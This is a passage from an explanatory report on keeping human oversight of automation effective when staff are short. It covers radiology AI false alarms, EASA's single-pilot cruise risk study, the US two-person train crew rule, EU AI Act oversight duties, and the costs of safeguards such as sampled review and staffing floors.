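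Parikh and Lexa also describe one reason checking can become more tiring. Some radiologists who overrule an AI tool's false alarm now add an explanation to their report, because they fear a lawsuit if they turn out to be wrong. Agreeing with the tool requires no explanation, so it is easier on a short-staffed day. If an explanation takes two minutes and a radiologist overrules 15 false alarms a day, that adds up to half an hour a day defending decisions that were right.

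### What people cannot report about their own checking

Operators can usually say whether they had training or time, but they can't count the errors they missed. A survey, like an error log, can therefore make a tool look better when people check its work badly. A careless reviewer will probably also think well of her own checking. Complaints about a tool may mean that people are checking it properly. The FDA reviewer who found two minor mistakes may have found all of them, but someone else would have to check the same work to confirm that.

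Who answers also affects the results. If 30 per cent of staff think a tool adds to their work, and they are twice as likely as their colleagues to return the questionnaire, they will make up 46 per cent of the replies. Readers can use the response rate to judge how large this bias could be, but not its direction.

Most of the organisations that collect or publicise these opinions have a stake in what people report. The controllers' union, NATCA, wants more hiring, vendors want sales, and an agency that has announced a successful launch does not want to withdraw it. FDA employees who had just seen colleagues lose their jobs had reason to resent a tool that might replace more of them, though they also risked their own jobs by talking to reporters.

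Studies that time people at work are more objective than opinion surveys, but they also involve conflicts of interest. Parikh and Lexa discuss a review of 48 studies of AI's effect on efficiency in medical imaging. Nineteen of the studies had a relevant declared conflict of interest, and another six had a potential one. About two-thirds of the studies that measured time found that AI saved time, but the reviewers found no significant effect when they combined the comparable studies.

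Survey questions would be more useful if they were about things people can remember and others can verify. Instead of asking "Do you check the tool's output?", which encourages people to say yes, researchers could ask "For how many of yesterday's outputs did you open the original document?" An employer could compare that number with the system's logs and with how many colleagues were on duty that day.

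## Rules that require proof or minimum staffing before automation replaces people

The FAA extended SMART during its validation period without publishing a standard the tool had to meet. Other regulators under pressure to let automation replace people have asked for proof first. The best-documented case is a proposal to leave one pilot alone at the controls of an airliner for hours at a time.

### One pilot in the cruise

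EU rules require two pilots at the controls of every jet airliner. Travel Tomorrow reports that between 2019 and 2022 the manufacturers Airbus and Dassault applied to the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) to relax this rule for the cruise, the long middle part of a flight. One pilot would fly with the autopilot on while the other slept.

The manufacturers presented the proposal partly as a response to pilot shortages, according to AVweb's *Proposal Launched For Single-Pilot Airline Ops During Cruise Flight Phase*. They also said it would give crews better rest. The longest flights now carry extra pilots so that some can sleep. Flying with two pilots instead of three would both relieve a shortage and cut the wage bill, so it is hard to tell which motive mattered more.

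Aviación al Día (2023) reports that EASA ruled out single-pilot operation for entire flights by 2030, but was considering letting one pilot fly alone during cruise from 2027. Pilots with medical conditions or too little experience would not have been allowed to fly alone.

EASA commissioned the Dutch and German aerospace centres to find out whether cruising with one pilot at the controls could be as safe as with two. The researchers surveyed pilots, interviewed manufacturers and ran two simulator experiments. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) compile the results in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*. In the experiments, the resting pilot was away for 150 minutes, including time to wake up and be briefed. Pilots may already nap in their seats, but for 45 minutes at most.

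The first hazard is that the lone pilot falls ill or loses consciousness. In an older simulation, a colleague took 90 seconds on average to notice a pilot's subtle incapacitation. The researchers found no instrument that could detect every form of incapacitation. If cabin crew checked on the pilot every 15 minutes, a collapse at a random moment would go unnoticed for seven and a half minutes on average, five times as long as in the simulation. Cargo flights may have no cabin crew.

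Fatigue affects both pilots. In one experiment, 80 per cent of crews reported high fatigue during the solo period, and several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep. The resting pilot may be groggy for up to 35 minutes after waking. The trial procedure barred that pilot from decisions for a fixed time, but most participants found this hard to obey, and thought it especially unrealistic if that pilot was the captain.

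The lone pilot also has nobody to check her decisions. During a simulated medical emergency, one pilot chose the wrong airport to divert to, and the crew corrected the mistake only after the other pilot returned. One error is little evidence of how often this would happen, but Rutten and colleagues found no technology or procedure that could fully replace the second pilot's check.

Some results were more encouraging. The lone pilot's workload was comfortable in normal flight, and crews handled an engine fire equally well whether or not they had just cut short a rest. But the experiment was small, and the resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire began.

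Rutten and colleagues concluded that equivalent safety "can currently not be demonstrated", which is different from showing that solo cruise is more dangerous. The manufacturers had not given the researchers details of several key systems, including those for monitoring the pilot, so nobody could estimate how well those systems would work. The proposal failed because EASA required its supporters to prove that it was safe, and the same evidence might not have stopped it if opponents had been required to prove that it was dangerous.

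IFALPA, the international pilots' federation, doubts that the risks of solo cruise could ever be managed. Its members' jobs are at stake, but the study supports its narrower claim that nobody has yet shown how to manage those risks.

The study also weakens the case that solo cruise would relieve a shortage. Rutten and colleagues expected no economic benefit unless regulators relaxed the limits on pilots' working hours, and found no sign that regulators planned to do so. Without that change, airlines would presumably still need extra pilots on the longest flights.

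By January 2025, EASA had moved its decision on reduced-crew operations from 2027 to 2030 (Goytia, 2025, *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*). EASA now says that new cockpit technology must first be shown to improve safety in ordinary two-pilot flights.

This lets developers test the technology while a second pilot is still there, but incapacitations are too rare to accumulate quickly. By the rule of three, showing that a monitor misses fewer than 5 per cent of incapacitations takes about 60 cases without a miss. Rutten and colleagues put the probability of sudden, complete incapacitation among older pilots at around one in a million. If that is a rate per hour, 60 cases would take about 60 million pilot-hours. Developers will probably have to simulate most incapacitations and use ordinary flights mainly to count false alarms.

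### Two people on a freight train

American railways wanted smaller crews mainly to save money. In *Railroads Ask 11th Circ. To Void New Train Crew Size Rule* (Chiem, 2024), the large railways argue that a federal rule requiring two-person crews would make their labour costs surge. Because this argument is about wages, the dispute is poor evidence about staff shortages. It better illustrates what happens when a regulator has little data.

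The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), which regulates railway safety, has reversed its position twice. It proposed a two-person crew rule in 2016 after comparing two accidents involving oil trains. A train with a one-person crew had run away at Lac-Mégantic in Quebec, killing 47 people. The other train, at Casselton in North Dakota, had a crew of three, according to the rail union SMART, and nobody died. This comparison can suggest how an extra person might help in an emergency, but the accidents differ in too many other ways to show how much safer a larger crew is.

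The FRA withdrew the proposal in 2019. According to FreightWaves' *Federal Railroad Administration nixes proposed crew size mandate*, the agency said that railways had a strong safety record without such a rule and that the rule could hold back innovation. A federal appeals court rejected the withdrawal in 2021, and in April 2024, under a different president, the FRA made two-person crews the general requirement.

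The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA)'s final rule, *Train Crew Size Safety Requirements*, allows some one-person train crews but makes railways justify them. It exempts some one-person operations that do not pose significant safety risks, and smaller railways can start or continue certain others if they meet conditions. METRO Magazine notes that before the rule, a railway could have switched to one-person crews without assessing the risks or even telling the FRA.

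The railways call the rule "an unsubstantiated mandate" and say that hundreds of smaller railways already use one-person crews successfully, according to FreightWaves' *Railroads want feds to scrap 2-person train crew rule*. The objection is reasonable, since the FRA had little direct evidence that a second person prevents accidents. But an accident-free record on small railways is also weak evidence that one-person crews are as safe. Suppose two-person crews have one serious accident per million miles. A railway that ran one-person trains for two million miles without an accident could still have a true rate of up to 1.5 per million. Small railways may also run shorter and slower trains than the largest companies, which run some trains over three miles long.

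On 11 August 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the two-person crew rule by two votes to one in *Florida East Coast Railway LLC versus Federal Railroad Administration* (2026). FreightWaves' *Federal court upholds challenge to FRA's two-person rail crew rule* reports that the majority found "none of the railroads' arguments have merit", although the headline suggests the opposite outcome. The dissenting judge's objections included the FRA's change of position, according to Notice & Comment's *Eleventh Circuit Review—Reviewed*. In September the railways asked the full court to rehear the case, according to *Rail Industry Wants Full 11th Circ. To Review FRA Rule* (Curley, 2026). They have also asked the Trump administration to repeal the rule, and a Republican congressman introduced a bill to repeal it in 2025.

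With so little data, the outcome depended heavily on which side had to provide proof. In 2019 the FRA declined to regulate small crews because it saw no proof that they were dangerous. By 2024 it wanted railways to show that small crews were safe.

### What Article 14 requires

Crew rules specify how many people must be present. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, instead requires that the people present be able to oversee the system.

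Article 14 applies to high-risk systems and is mostly about design. People must be able to understand a system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Neither article sets a minimum time per check or a maximum number of outputs per person. Gan and Gan point out that the Act also does not specify how people should stay competent when AI does the routine work, or how to verify that they could do that work without it.

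Suppose an emergency call centre uses AI to rank calls by urgency, a use the Act classes as high-risk. The centre trains one dispatcher, gives her authority to overrule the AI and assigns her twice as many recommendations as she has time to check. The centre could still plausibly claim to have met both requirements. A court might decide that oversight without enough time is not "effective" under Article 14, but probably only after something had gone wrong.

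The Act sets a minimum number of human reviewers only for AI that identifies people remotely from a face or other physical feature. At least two people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. The Act sets no such minimum for medicine or emergency calls.

These duties are also not yet in force. In July 2026, an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as ranking emergency calls, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws.

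Aviation largely has its own rules. The EU AI Act lists road traffic management as a high-risk use, but not air traffic control. EU officials must take the Act's requirements into account when they write aviation rules for AI that performs a safety function. In practice, most of the detail comes from EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency.

### EASA's levels of AI

EASA's 2024 guidance on machine learning divides systems into three levels according to how the work is shared with people.

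| Level | Role of the AI | Role of the person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Provides information or helps with a decision | Decides and acts |
| 2 | Works with the person and may carry out some decisions | Supervises and can take over |
| 3 | Decides and acts by itself | Steps in if needed, or has no role |

The developer must define the conditions in which the system will operate, show that its training data represent them, and test the finished model on separate data. Users must get explanations they can act on, and someone must monitor the system once it is in service. The requirements become stricter as the AI gains authority and as its errors become more dangerous.

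This would address much of the third link in the shortage account, because a developer has to show that the tool is reliable before it enters service, but it would do less to address the fourth. A tool like SMART would probably be at level 1, since managers decide whether to accept its recommendations. If managers were so busy that they accepted every recommendation, the recommendations would in effect become the decisions, but the tool's official level would not change. To prevent this, a regulator would need to limit managers' workload as well as assess the software.

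EASA is moving towards requirements for particular parts of aviation, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). Workload limits would fit better in these requirements than in general rules, because the time needed for a check varies so much from job to job.

### Six safeguards and what they cost

| Safeguard | Reason to think it works | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks set before a trial | Clinical trials such as MASAI use them to prevent a convenient choice of results | A good tool may narrowly fail and have to wait |
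| Parallel running | Compares staff and tool on the same cases | Saves no staff time during the test |
| Independent review of a sample | Measures errors that nobody noticed | Takes expert time and leaves most errors uncorrected |
| Regular practice without the tool | Recent practice predicts pilots' manual skill | Slows work or takes people off the roster |
| Staffing floors | Accident investigations show what a missing colleague might have done | Causes overtime or closures if nobody is available |
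| Reduced service | Restores the time available for each check | Delays passengers or patients |

Setting benchmarks in advance takes almost no extra work. Suppose an agency measures ten unrelated outcomes of a tool that makes no difference, and each has a 5 per cent chance of looking better by luck. The chance that at least one looks better is about 40 per cent, so an agency that chooses its measure afterwards can often announce a success. The main difficulty is choosing a benchmark that matters, since one such as "no accidents in 90 days" would be easy to meet and prove very little.

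In parallel running, staff do the work as before while the tool processes the same cases, and nobody acts on its output. This is the safest test, but one of the hardest for a short-staffed service to run. If a tool would save five minutes a case, a service that runs it in parallel for 1,000 cases gives up the 83 hours it could have saved and needs time to compare the results. Parallel running also cannot show whether staff will defer to the tool once they see its answers.

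Independent review of a sample takes less work and can continue while the tool is in use. An expert judges a random selection of cases without seeing the tool's answers. If 1 per cent of outputs are wrong, a sample of 300 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one error. Reviewing 300 cases at ten minutes each takes 50 hours. The second read of DERM's discharges shows that this kind of review can find missed cancers, but reviewing a small sample mainly measures errors and prevents few of them.

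Some regulators already require regular practice. Gan and Gan report that an American nuclear reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter to keep an active licence. An operator who works less must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning. Airline pilots must have made three take-offs and landings in the past 90 days.

A study of 126 airline pilots, which Gan and Gan cite, found that recent practice predicted performance on a manual approach better than total experience did. The study was observational, so better pilots may have chosen to fly by hand more often. Encouraging practice may not be enough. The FAA urged airlines in 2013 to have pilots fly manually more often, but government auditors found three years later that the agency was not in a good position to determine how often they did. A practice rule should therefore require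 a count of the hours and, preferably, a test of the skill itself, as in the protocol Gan and Gan propose.

In their simulation, keeping enough skill to catch at least half of errors during an outage added no cost with the two weaker automated checkers, because the organisation would have kept that much anyway. With the best checker, it raised total costs by about 15 per cent. During an outage, the organisation could also tell its reviewers to flag anything doubtful. Letting false alarms rise from 5 to 20 per cent raised detection from 21.5 to 50.6 per cent without more training, but a short-staffed team would need time to deal with the false alarms.

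Staffing floors are expensive in round-the-clock services. Keeping one more controller on duty at all times takes 8,760 hours a year. If each controller is available for 1,602 hours, as the FAA's model assumed in 2024, the service needs five or six more controllers before allowing for breaks. If it meets the floor through overtime, the controller filling in for an absent colleague may be exhausted. The wording of the rule also matters. A minimum number of people in the building would not have helped at Reagan National, where the tower had enough people on duty to separate the two positions.

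Regulators can also tighten or remove minimum staffing rules. In September 2026 the FAA ended a 40-year-old exemption that had let a single pilot fly certain Cessna business jets, affecting about 1,250 aircraft (Comoglio, 2026, *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500*).

A small cut in service can greatly reduce the number of missed errors. Suppose the team in the earlier capacity example has time to check only 54 of the tool's 60 outputs an hour and misses 0.23 errors an hour. If it cuts the number of outputs by 10 per cent, it can check them all and misses 0.11. The FAA's flight cuts in November 2025 show that such reductions are possible, though no study has measured their effect on checking. Emergency lines need one of the other safeguards.

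### When waiting does harm

The strictest safeguards keep a tool out of use, and people may die while a good tool waits. Suppose a sound tool would prevent two deaths a month and a flawed one would cause ten. If p is the probability that the tool is flawed, and a month's test would settle the matter, waiting saves lives on average when

**10p > 2(1 − p), so p > 17%**

In a short-staffed hospital, where patients wait longer, the sound tool might prevent five deaths a month. Waiting for proof would then be worthwhile only if p were above 33 per cent. A shortage can therefore be a good reason to accept weaker proof.

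But a service can usually adopt a tool early and still have safeguards such as benchmarks, sampled reviews and regular practice. NICE's conditional approval of DERM, for example, combines early use with monitoring and a date for reconsidering the approval. The calculation applies only to safeguards that withhold the tool's benefits.

Waiting was relatively easy for EASA because every airliner still had two pilots in the meantime. The delay may have left pilots more tired, since solo cruise would have given them more chances to sleep, but Rutten and colleagues could not tell whether it would have reduced their fatigue overall. A hospital with thousands of unread scans has more reason to start using a promising tool early and review a sample of its output.
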